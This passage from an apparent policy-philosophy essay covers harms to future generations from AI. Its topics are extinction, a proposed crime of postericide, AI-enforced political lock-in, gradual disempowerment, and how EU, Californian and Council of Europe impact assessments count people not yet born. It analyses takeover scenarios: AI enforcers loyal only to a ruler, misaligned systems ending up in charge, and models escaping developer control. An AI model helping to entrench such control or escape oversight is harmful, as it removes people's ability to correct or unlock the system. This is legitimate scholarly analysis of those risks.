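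We also know that the species will end one day, and most of us carry on regardless. Our projects seem to need a few more generations, but probably not another million years. Scheffler's argument therefore gives the living a stake in the birth of people like Otto, but probably not in the birth of everyone who might come after him. It also treats the unborn as mattering only for what they contribute to our lives. If people in 2026 stopped caring about the future, this objection to extinction would weaken, even though the loss to later generations would be just as great.

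### The value of humanity itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that the additional loss is the loss of humanity itself. The reason he favours for ensuring humanity's survival is that it has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. He contrasts this with the reason that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. Someone might preserve a great work of art for a similar reason, without thinking that the world needs as many paintings as possible.

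Frick rejects the first reason by drawing on the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. He uses an example from the philosopher John Broome. When a government makes a road safer, it saves some lives, and those people go on to have many generations of descendants. The descendants' total well-being far exceeds that of the people saved, yet officials routinely leave it out when they decide what the safer road is worth. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that officials instead leave it out because we know almost nothing about how the descendants' lives will go. When we do know something, as with genetic screening that would spare future children a disability, we count the effect on them.

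Frick's positive view can stand even if they are right about roads. It accounts for Parfit's comparison fairly well, because the surviving one per cent could continue humanity, whereas nobody could after a complete extinction. It also puts no pressure on anyone to have more children than they want. The duty it supports is undirected, meaning that the company should not destroy something so valuable but doesn't owe this to Ruth.

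One difficulty is deciding what has to survive. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that the concept is less clear than it looks, and that whether we should prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity". A few thousand people in a sealed shelter would preserve humanity as a biological species, but if its value lies in art, science and self-government, a much larger population could lose most of that value without going extinct.

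McKinnon doubts that anyone can easily show that humanity's continuation is good in itself, apart from being good for people or anything else. She thinks the best hope may be an appeal to aesthetic value. That would be a weak basis for asking living patients to wait for a treatment, since few people would let a patient die to save a painting. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects them to eventually favour hastening extinction. If so, an impartial case for survival that holds in 2026 might not hold forever, but that possibility does little to justify a company in causing extinction by 2060.

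### A crime of endangering humanity

McKinnon proposes a new international crime, *postericide*, committed through intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She does not base the crime on the badness of complete extinction, because she doubts that international criminal law should protect beauty, the progress of knowledge or the conditions for valuing things. International criminal law already deals with threats to people's security, and a world close to extinction would be extremely insecure for everyone in it.

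She considers humanity near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is at work, meaning a process that would rapidly reduce the population or kill everyone if it continued. A small population alone doesn't qualify, because a few thousand people could be safe if they lived in conditions that let them reproduce reliably. Someone commits postericide by creating an extinction mechanism or making an existing one worse.

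The offence works like drunk driving. A driver over the alcohol limit breaks the law even if he gets home without hitting anyone, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. A court could likewise try a company's executives before any disaster took place. McKinnon thinks those responsible could be answerable to future people as members of a shared human community, or to their own contemporaries, who are owed just institutions that will last. Only the second avoids the problem of rights for people who never exist, but it would be enough to justify the law.

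Recklessness is especially important for AI, since a developer is unlikely to want to destroy humanity. *International criminal law and the future of humanity* proposes a rival crime, *omnicide*, which covers only the intentional destruction of humanity. Omnicide would apply to a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen but not to a company that took a reckless risk with a powerful model, whereas McKinnon's definition could cover both.

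McKinnon admits that it would be a large legal step. Domestic courts often punish people for creating dangers, but international criminal law has no precedent for such crimes, and its existing offences require intention. AI also fits her test awkwardly. She follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we may ignore precise probabilities if the possible loss is massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the danger is likely enough. A danger meets the last condition only if we understand well how the loss would come about and can see the conditions for it accumulating. But McKinnon lists AI among the dangers for which we have much less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change. The AI Security Institute's warning in late 2026 that safety techniques might not keep up is a reason for concern, but it does not provide a well-understood mechanism.

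A prosecutor would also have to show what the executives knew. In McKinnon's account, reckless people are aware that the danger they impose is impermissible, so an executive who sincerely believed the model was safe might escape conviction. One who had published warnings about extinction could hardly plead ignorance, which would give companies a reason to keep quiet about the risk. McKinnon has a similar worry, that the law could make near extinction more likely by leading powerful people to hide what they were doing, and she accepts that this would be a reason not to adopt it.

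She also accepts that people could suffer comparable damage to their security without any danger of extinction, for instance under a tyrannical world government. Postericide would not cover that, but people would still be born under such a government and could complain of what earlier generations had done to them.

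## Lock-in: people who exist but cannot change their world

No government has yet made itself permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and the Aztec empire about a century. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine why states have fallen in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They list foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion by soldiers or citizens. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove all of these causes.

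### How AI could make an order permanent

Suppose that in 2040 the government of the world's dominant power wants its constitution to hold forever. It needs an exact record of what the constitution means. A written text is a poor record because later readers cannot question its writers. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology has created, for example. The government could instead train an AGI to understand the constitution, question it about thousands of hard cases, and store the system. Officials in 2140 could then run the stored copy and ask it about a new case.

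Computer memory decays, but extra copies can correct the errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming wrong before the next check. Using the majority value from three copies lowers the chance of a wrong result to about three in a million, and using five copies lowers it to about one in a hundred million. This assumes that errors in the copies are independent. A meteorite that hit the building could damage all the copies there at once, so the government would keep copies on several continents.

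An AGI that governs also has to learn, and Finnveden and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that what it learns might change its goals. They propose giving less power to systems that have been learning for a long time. The government can reset most systems often, have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones, and restart the original version to settle disputes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares restarting the original to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If some argument reliably changed the system's goals, a cautious government could keep that argument away from it, or halt progress in philosophy altogether.

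Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. In research summarised in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a ruler would never die, and his troops would never defect. The troops' loyalty probably matters more than the ruler's immortality, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

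The government must also stop anyone else from growing strong enough to overthrow it. It might only have to control powerful weapons, rival armies and unauthorised departures into space, but Finnveden and colleagues think it could afford to watch everyone all the time. In 2022 it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain, and they expected the price to fall. The order might not need a single world power. MacAskill suggests that countries could bind one another through treaties that AI enforces, or that defence could become so much easier than attack that the balance of power never shifts again.

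The government does not need all of this at the start. If it can secure its position for ten years, it may use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive step could therefore come years before anyone builds the machinery that makes the order permanent.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to lock-in that nobody has to plan. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and obey most laws without coercion, so they have to keep enough people reasonably content. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour. If AI did most of the work, it would also generate much of the tax revenue, and governments would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. States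 that live on oil revenue already have some of this independence from their citizens.

Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law meant, so voters would be choosing between people who decided very little. Resistance in one area could fail because of changes in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the profits lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

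Otto, born in 2071, could end up as powerless as he would be under a deliberate takeover, but he would find it harder to say who had wronged him. His vote would have lost its value because thousands of ministries and companies each bought an AI system that seemed sensible at the time, without any official intending that result.

### Doubts about permanence

Finnveden and colleagues argue that extreme stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They think an institution backed by a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do. The three reply that a dominant government could make do with human-level AI and could use very slow and expensive checks because it would have no competitors. If developers never solve the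 problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with the wrong goals to end up in charge, which would hardly give Otto more say. Solving it could also be dangerous. *Here Are The Pathways* includes "successful alignment to bad values" among the ways an AI-enabled coup could lead to totalitarian rule.

They are also unsure about cybersecurity. A world with one centre of power might be vulnerable to a hack that a more divided world would survive.

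A more general reason to doubt lock-in is that people have tried to make many things permanent, and nearly all of them have changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that constant change need not continue, but not that there is a state in which society would settle. For that he relies on the mechanisms above, which depend on technology that nobody has built. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but does not calculate a probability for either.

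*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of a gradual route to lock-in assume uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, which an automated state might not. Kulveit's group makes a good case that people could lose influence, but a weaker one that they could never recover it, because voters might act while their votes still counted.

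Many of these doubts concern enormous periods of time, but Otto's complaint does not depend on the order lasting that long. If the order that began in 2040 lasts until he dies in 2155, aged eighty-four, he will have spent his whole life under it, and its collapse in 2200 would not help him.

### The rights at stake

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, begins with the right of all peoples to self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status". It also gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs and to vote in genuine periodic elections. An election is arguably not genuine if the winners cannot change anything important.

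Philosophers in the republican tradition add *freedom from domination*. On Philip Pettit's influential account, I am unfree if someone has a power to interfere in my life that I cannot control, even if they never use it. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him go where he likes. The slave still does everything by permission and has to hope that the master stays kind.

A fixed constitution can dominate people too, though this is less obvious because an AI that only applies rules has no moods, and the founders who wrote the rules may be dead. Otto is still subject to the founders' will, and in one respect he is worse off than the slave, who can at least plead with his master. The AI would also have to interpret the rules in cases the founders never imagined, and nobody could overrule it.

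These rights apply to lock-in much more easily than to extinction, because Otto exists. He is thirty in 2101, when the AI prevents him from changing the law. This interference continues throughout his life, and someone could end it by unlocking the system, whereas the man who buried the bomb was long dead when it killed Mira. People alive today also have a claim, since Hanna would lose freedom later in life, much like the complainants in *Neubauer*.

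The non-identity problem is also easier to answer. Otto may owe his existence to the lock-in, but a life without any political say plausibly falls below the minimum set by the threshold account of harm. Peoples also have a right to self-determination, and a people outlives its members. The Kenyan people exists in 2026 and, barring a catastrophe, will exist in 2101, whichever individuals then belong to it. If it can amend its constitution in 2026 but not in 2101, it will have lost a power. Anyone who thinks a people's rights are only shorthand for its members' rights will reject this argument and rely on the threshold account instead.

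Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in more broadly, as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. This definition includes extinction and, as they acknowledge, a thoughtful society that could change its mind but is unlikely to. Otto has no complaint of domination against that society, because he and his contemporaries can change it, even if they are unlikely to want to.

### Four orders that AI could enforce

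Each of these orders begins in 2040, and AI enforces it from then on.

| Order | Who chose it | Can people change it in 2101? | Does it respect basic rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | One ruler | No | No |
| Benevolent AI trustee | Four in five voters, in a referendum | No | Yes, except political participation |
| Constitution that is hard to amend | An elected assembly | Yes, with difficulty | Yes |
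| Ban on slavery | An elected assembly | No | Yes |

Under the autocracy, Otto goes to prison for criticising the ruler. This would wrong him even if the regime were going to fall the following year, but permanence makes the wrong worse by removing the usual ways to end the regime. The guards will never have doubts, and a general strike would not hurt the ruler.

The trustee is harder to condemn. It runs the hospitals well, keeps the peace and lets people criticize it freely. Otto wants his town to run its own schools, but the trustee refuses because it predicts that the children would learn slightly less. No election can change its mandate. Someone who cares only about how well people live might see nothing wrong with this.

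One answer is that the trustee's founders could have made mistakes. A trustee built with the best intentions of 1790 might have kept women from voting ever since. But even if the mandate contains no mistakes, on the republican view Otto still lives by permission, like the slave with the kind master. That seems right. Many colonised peoples demanded independence without first proving that their own officials would run public services better. The wrong done to Otto is still much less serious than imprisonment.

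The constitution follows the American rules for amendments. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose one, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it. Otto campaigns for a change and wins over 60 per cent of the country, but he fails. He can try again, and Americans have amended their constitution twenty-seven times. Still, thirteen small states with less than 5 per cent of the American population could block an amendment, so a change that the rules allow can have almost no chance of passing.

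AI enforcement would also make a constitution more rigid, even if its text stayed the same. People now change what a constitution does by appointing judges who read it differently, or by quietly stopping enforcement of a clause. Neither would work if an AI decided every case as Madison would have. A constitution that AI enforced exactly would need an easier amendment procedure to leave people as free as they are under the same text today.

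The ban on slavery is as permanent as the autocracy, but Otto has little reason to complain about it because nobody is entitled to own another person. The Covenant allows no exception to its own ban on slavery, even in a national emergency. The ban also protects self-government, because a slave cannot take part in it as an equal.

The wording of a slavery ban could still cause trouble. The American constitution prohibits slavery "except as a punishment for crime", and people in 2101 might want to end forced prison labour as well, or to protect digital minds if there are any. They could do so by ordinary law if the ban only sets a minimum. But if the AI treats the founders' definition of slavery as final, it locks in their oversights along with the ban itself.

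The enforcer is a bigger worry, because a machine that could prevent slavery everywhere for ever would probably need to watch everyone and overpower anyone, so it could also enforce an autocracy. The ban is permanent only if people cannot switch the machine off, and then they live under a power they cannot check, even though its task is narrow. It would be safer to make the prohibition permanent in law and let people replace whatever enforces it, accepting some risk that they will one day fail to do so.

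### What separates the four

Otto would have no complaint about the ban on slavery even if a dictator had imposed it. If 99 per cent of voters had approved the trustee, he would still have a complaint, because he was not one of them. Who decided matters a great deal to people alive in 2040, but for people born later, it matters more whether they can decide again. Women and enslaved people had no vote on the American constitution, and it has much of its authority today because later Americans could amend it and did.

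If voters could instead rewrite the trustee's mandate every ten years, the trustee would resemble an unusually powerful civil service, and most of the objection to it would disappear. But a chance to abolish the autocracy every ten years would not excuse it, because it would still imprison its critics in the meantime.

A political order that violates basic rights wrongs the people under it, whether or not they can change it. An order that respects their other rights still wrongs them if it denies them control over political decisions in general. A permanent rule is easiest to defend if it is narrow and protects rights that people need to govern themselves.

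### Jefferson and the rule of the dead

Parliaments have always bound later generations, so AI lock-in might seem only a more thorough version of an old practice. Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but must not ruin it for those who come next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that no generation should take on debts that would last longer than that, and that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years. He called enforcing one for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

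Madison replied the following February that some debts mainly benefit the people who inherit them, and he suggested that the debt from the war of independence was one of these. He argued that if laws kept lapsing, nobody could be sure of their property. He also thought that people tacitly consent to a law when they leave it in place. Madison was more convincing about ordinary laws, because people are born every day rather than in separate generations every nineteen years, and no generation can start from nothing.

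But his point about consent assumes that people could repeal the law if they objected. Jefferson had already argued that the power of repeal was too weak a safeguard, because factions and bribery often prevent a majority from getting its way. People under a locked-in order would lack even that safeguard, so their silence would not show that they consented.

AI also changes who enforces the law. When Americans obey a law from 1789, living judges and police officers enforce it, and they could stop. Past generations have always needed this cooperation from the living to keep their laws in effect. AI enforcers would remove that need, making Jefferson's phrase about force literally true.

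Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes something close to Jefferson's rule. Major international laws and treaties would include reauthorisation clauses, so later governments would have to renew these agreements to keep them in force.

However, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) points out that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while the future is uncertain. The standard example is insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes. Two countries that do not know which of them will lead in AI might agree in 2027 to share power, and both would gain from the protection. Once one country is far ahead, it has little reason to sign, and if the treaty came up for renewal in 2046, the leading country could let it lapse. Otto might well be better off under the treaty than under the winner's terms. This is a good reason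 for commitments that last longer than nineteen years, but the two countries could still allow changes that both peoples approve.

### People who approve of the order that shaped them

MacAskill thinks that people living under a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse it, because the ruler would have designed them to. It sounds odd to call someone a victim when he is content and would vote to keep the regime if asked.

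Otto's approval counts for little if the regime produced it and made sure that nothing could change it. Every society shapes its children, and most people who grow up in a democracy approve of democracy, but they can meet other views, change their minds and then try to change the rules. People born as subjects of a king have become republicans. If Otto could still change his mind, he has a right that he does not currently want to use, like a contented citizen who does not vote.

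It is much harder to say what is owed to someone whose makers left him unable to question them at all. He would never feel the loss, and he would not have existed otherwise. He arguably falls below a decent minimum, but this is less clear than it was with unsafe water, and his makers would point out that he is happy. The more thoroughly a ruler shapes later generations, the more lock-in resembles extinction, because the people who would have objected are never born.

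### Entrenching human rights

Defenders of human rights also want to put some things beyond the reach of majorities. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity or abolish democracy. Finnveden and colleagues agree that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest institutions that resist all change except from sources people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Unlike the trustee's mandate, which restricts later people's choices, a permanent guarantee of free elections lets them make more decisions for themselves.

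People can be wrong about what deserves permanent protection. In 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead. Even if the earlier amendment had passed, later Americans could have defied it or written a new constitution. If AI had enforced it perfectly, they could have done neither. This is a strong reason to keep any permanent list of rights very short and to leave people in charge of enforcing it.

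## Where future people could enter an AI impact assessment

A model that a company releases in December 2026 could harm Hanna, who is six, as well as Ines, who will be born in 2045, and Otto, who will be born in 2071. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on AI assessment with people like Hanna in mind. Few of the rules exclude Ines and Otto outright, but most give an assessor no reason to consider them.

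### What the law in Europe and California counts

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their work, to list "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" by the system's use "in the specific context". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

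These words do not limit the list to people who are already alive. A school authority that buys a system to sort pupils could list children who will start school in 2035, and probably should if it means to keep the system that long. Still, an assessor who reads "likely" and "specific context" will think first of the people whose files the system will process. The article's only explicit requirement about time is that deployers state how long and how often they intend to use the system. A bank that plans to use a credit-scoring model for three years would write "three years", even if wrongly turning down a family leaves that family poorer for thirty years.

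Deployers do not yet have to comply with Article 27, which concerns systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The duty would have started in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. According to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the obligations for many Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the wording about affected groups. It does let deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the whole assessment to data protection. Otto would lose more from the shortcut than Hanna, because no organisation holds data about someone who will be born in 2071. The amending law also requires the AI Office, the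 European Commission body that helps enforce the Act, to write a template questionnaire for deployers. The template could include a question about effects that continue after an organisation stops using the system, without any change to the Act.

A lawyer could also cite the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights to argue for a wide reading of "groups". Its preamble states that enjoying rights entails "duties with regard to other persons, to the human community and to future generations", so the duties concern future generations as well as living people. But a duty "with regard to" future generations is not necessarily owed to them, and a preamble guides the interpretation of other provisions without giving anyone an enforceable right.

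Developing a general-purpose model does not by itself bring a company under Article 27. Developers of the most capable models must instead assess *systemic risk*, which the Act defines to include foreseeable negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". A society outlives its members, so this definition could cover a harm in 2071 without anyone having to decide whether Otto has rights in 2026. The definition suits an undirected duty, but it sets no time period, so it also allows a developer to consider only the society of the next few years.

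California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

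Ines's death would count as much as Hanna's here, because the definition has no rule about when the victims were born. But an extinction passes the threshold at the fifty-first death, and further deaths, including Ines's, don't change the result. Lock-in under an AI-enforced order would not count as a catastrophic risk at all if the order took power without killing people or destroying property, even though it could govern Otto for his whole life. A slow loss of human influence through thousands of separate purchases would not count either, because it is not a single incident.

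### A question about sixty years

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made the most direct attempt to get assessors to think about time. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), which the institute produced for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, proposes a questionnaire in which project teams choose the widest period over which their system could affect people.

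Effects that last less than a year raise no warning. Effects that last one to ten years are a moderate risk factor, and anything longer is a major one, with separate bands for ten to twenty years, twenty to sixty years, and more than sixty. The final band is "over lifetimes and across future generations". A harm that reaches future generations therefore gets the same rating as one that lasts fifteen years.

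Unlike the other bands, the final band calls for the team to form an oversight board that represents those affected, and to carry out a full human rights impact assessment, if effects beyond sixty years could reach more than 100,000 people. Leslie and colleagues do not explain how a board would represent people who do not exist yet, or whether such people count toward the 100,000.

Counting future people would make little difference to how a frontier model is rated on the other questions about scope. The top band for the number of rights-holders is "over 1,000,000", and the top band for geographical reach is the global population. A popular chatbot is already in both, so adding every person born in the next thousand years would not change its rating.

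The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted a shorter method, known as HUDERIA, in November 2024, and member governments approved a first set of detailed questions for it in February 2026. The Council of Europe published both in *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Assessors must still consider "the widest time scale within which the AI system could affect persons and groups", but the question no longer mentions future generations. Assessors also no longer choose from bands or give a rating, and the method no longer includes the sixty-year trigger for an oversight board.

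The longest-term example given with the question is a system that sorts visa and citizenship applications by risk. A wrong refusal of citizenship can affect a family's grandchildren, though the example doesn't mention them. The Council of Europe stresses that countries should be able to adapt the method to their own needs, which may be why the fixed bands disappeared.

Under HUDERIA, assessors should also consider cumulative effects on "present and future potentially affected persons". The phrase might mean people who will be born later, or people alive now whom the system will reach next year. Someone representing future generations would argue for the first reading, while a project team short of time will probably adopt the second. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance with no legal force, so nobody has to decide which reading is correct.

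Some guidance is more clearly about living people. *AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, describes human rights as belonging to every person in the world "from cradle to grave". Read literally, this leaves Otto out in 2026 because he will not be born until 2071.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 that includes safeguarding "the interests of present and future generations" among its aims. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment turns the recommendation's principles into questions for project teams. Sustainability is one of those principles, so an assessor has somewhere to record a harm to someone not yet born. But the recommendation doesn't specify how many years ahead assessors should consider, and someone in a hurry could discuss only the system's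 electricity use.

Assessors would need a way to find the answer as well as better wording. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites systematic reviews that found methods lacking for anticipating indirect, cumulative, long-term and intergenerational effects. Her example is drones that reduce pesticide use on a field but may speed up the shift to large single-crop farms, which depend heavily on pesticides, because smallholders often have no access to the technology. An assessor who measures the chemicals on one field will miss this and call the drones a success. If assessors miss an effect like that within a decade, their forecasts for 2071 are unlikely to be reliable. They can more easily judge whether people in 2071 could still undo what the company is doing now.

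### One model, line by line

Suppose the company deciding whether to release its model in December 2026 chooses to carry out a HUDERIA assessment. Its engineers think the model could contribute to either of two disasters. In one, an AI-enforced order begins in 2040, and Otto is born into it. In the other, humanity dies out in 2060, so Ines dies and Ruth is never born. The assessors must estimate each disaster's probability, but they can fill in the other lines first.

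| Line | Otto, under lock-in | Ines, killed in 2060 | Ruth, never born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected groups | People born under the order | People born before 2060 | No entry as a future person |
| Severity | No political say for life | Death | No agreed measure |
| Number | About 13 billion in the first century | Up to about 4 billion | No definite number |
| Duration | As long as the order lasts | Permanent | Permanent |
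| Reversibility | Only if people can still unlock it | None | None |
| Consultation | Through a proxy | Through a proxy | Doubtful even through a proxy |
| Remedy | Possible during his life | None after the event | None |

Separate entries for living and future people, with children listed among the living because HUDERIA already has a question about them, would be more useful than a single entry for "humanity" on the company's first line. That entry would be accurate but wouldn't show who is included. The method also directs special attention to people with "particularly limited ability to influence how the system is designed and used". This description fits future people better than anyone, though the method's example is marginalised groups.

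To judge severity, the assessors have to identify who would suffer most. In the lock-in case this is plausibly Otto. Hanna can vote from eighteen and loses her say at twenty, but she has had some education in a free society and may remember how people once changed governments, while Otto has neither that education nor those memories. An assessment that covered only the living would miss the worst-affected group as well as the largest one.

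The figure of 13 billion, more than one and a half times the present population, assumes that births stay at about 130 million a year for a century, which they may not. Under HUDERIA, assessors can design their own way of combining the number of people with the other factors, so the company could record the estimate instead of ticking a top band. It would also have to record the share of each group exposed to the harm, which under lock-in is all of it.

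Reversibility is hard to assess for future people. The Council of Europe defines it as how far people can return to their situation before the impact, or to an equivalent one. Hanna had a vote before 2040 and could get it back, but Otto has no earlier situation to return to because he was born after the harm began. Assessors can avoid this problem as the threshold account of harm does, by comparing his position with a decent standard instead of his own past. For the generations after 2040, they would then record whether people could still reach that standard and who would have the power to let them.

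HUDERIA ranks four responses to a harm, from most to least preferred: avoiding it, reducing it, restoring the people affected, and compensating them. For Otto, restoration would mean unlocking the political order, and money would be a poor substitute even if the company still existed to pay it. For Ines, only the first two are available. This should change how the company treats the rest of the form. Assessors normally expect to review a system after release and correct their mistakes, and the Council of Europe recommends starting with a small pilot as one way to catch problems early, but neither helps with an extinction that comes without warning.

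Ruth belongs on the line for affected groups only if the company accepts that people who never exist can have interests. Leaving her off is not a mistake, because HUDERIA has another place to record the loss of all later generations. Along with individual rights, it lists the environment, democracy and the rule of law as areas of concern, and assessors can record damage to these without identifying each victim. The Council of Europe describes the list of seventeen areas as open-ended, so the company could add the survival of humanity as an eighteenth. That entry would express an undirected duty, meaning one owed to no particular person, so it would not depend on Ruth having a right to be born.

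Before going ahead, assessors using HUDERIA also consider whether the effects will be equitable across affected groups. If the model works well for twenty years, living people get cheaper goods and perhaps new medicines, while much of the danger falls on people born later. A release that looks fair among everyone alive in 2026 could look quite unfair once assessors include people born later, such as Ines and Otto.

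### Who could speak for people not yet born

Consultation is the one item in an impact assessment where future people cannot act for themselves. Under Principle 22 of the Maastricht text, states should ensure that future generations have effective representation in decisions that may affect their rights. The principle is not binding on governments, but several have tried some version of it.

Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner by law in 2015. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term, and makes recommendations. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow these recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. In the best-known dispute, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan for a new stretch of motorway near Newport. The Welsh first minister rejected the road in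 2019 because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe's opposition may have helped, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop the road.

The Welsh law has been less useful in court. In 2019 parents and pupils tried to use it to stop a school closing, but a High Court judge refused to let the case proceed. She read the law as setting a general aim for the benefit of a class of people, without giving individuals a claim. A commissioner can still press a public body to keep to such an aim, which is useful when the people affected, such as future generations, could not sue anyway.

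A guardian has a closer relationship to the person represented. Courts already appoint guardians for small children and for adults who cannot make their own decisions. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. Two people act for the river, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in it and one by the government. An AI company could similarly share the power to nominate guardians for future people, so that it does not choose its own critic.

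Youth delegates are easier to find. They know more than most officials about how AI is changing school and first jobs, and they have a large stake in the next sixty years. But a delegate who is twenty-two in 2026 will be sixty-seven when Otto is born. She may want cheap housing and a good job in 2030, and she is entitled to argue for them. If a release would bring her those things and leave the risk to people born after 2070, her interests conflict with Otto's. A company that consults her should record that it heard from a living person with her own interests.

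In 2015, researchers in Japan asked some residents of the town of Yahaba to discuss local policy as themselves and others to discuss it as if they were living in 2060. The second group gave more weight to difficult, long-term projects. This suggests that an AI assessment team could notice more if a few of its members took the same role. The exercise does not show what people in 2060 will want, because all the participants grew up in the twentieth century or soon after it.

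### Mandate, guesswork and capture

All these representatives lack a mandate in the ordinary sense. Otto cannot appoint, instruct or dismiss his representative. A baby cannot do these things either, but a court can replace the baby's guardian, and the child may one day complain. A representative of people born in 2071 will probably be dead before any of them can read what she said on their behalf. She has to answer instead to living people, who have interests of their own.

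Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001. The commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and give his opinion on bills, and preparing an opinion could delay a bill. Some members thought this gave an unelected official too much influence over their work. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post.

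Hungary's first commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He investigated complaints and could challenge projects that threatened the environment. At the start of 2012 Hungary merged his office into that of a general ombudsman, where a deputy with weaker powers now represents future generations.

The Israeli and Hungarian commissioners had the power to obstruct and lost their offices, while the Welsh one mainly advises and has survived. Three cases are too few to show that governments tolerate these bodies only while they are harmless, and Hungary reorganised its other specialist ombudsmen at the same time, so Fülöp's powers may not have been the reason he lost his office. The post of UN envoy for future generations has stalled even though it would have carried almost no formal power.

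Representatives also have to guess what future people will want. A person in 1850 could not have predicted what people in 1930 would think about divorce or the cinema, but could have said with confidence that they would need clean water, would not want to die at fifteen, and would want to be able to change laws they hated. A representative is most reliable about needs like these, which are also the interests that lock-in and extinction threaten most directly. She has much less evidence if the company asks whether people in 2071 would accept more surveillance in return for less crime.

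Future people will also disagree with one another. An early release might bring a cure for dementia in time for people born in 2030, while most of the added danger falls on those born after 2100. A single spokesperson can't argue for both positions, though she could present them separately. The company could instead appoint one spokesperson for each position. Either way, someone will still have to choose between them.

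Capture is the danger that a representative ends up serving whoever appoints or pays her. It is particularly serious when a private company makes the decision. A developer could hire a "guardian of the future" who always finds that people in 2071 would want the benefits of AI as early as possible. An opponent of AI could just as easily find someone to testify that they would want none of it. Since Otto cannot contradict either of them, others need to be able to check their reasoning. The company could let the representative see the assessment before release and publish her objections, and it could be required to answer them in writing. Her budget should come from a source the company does not control, such as a levy on all large developers.

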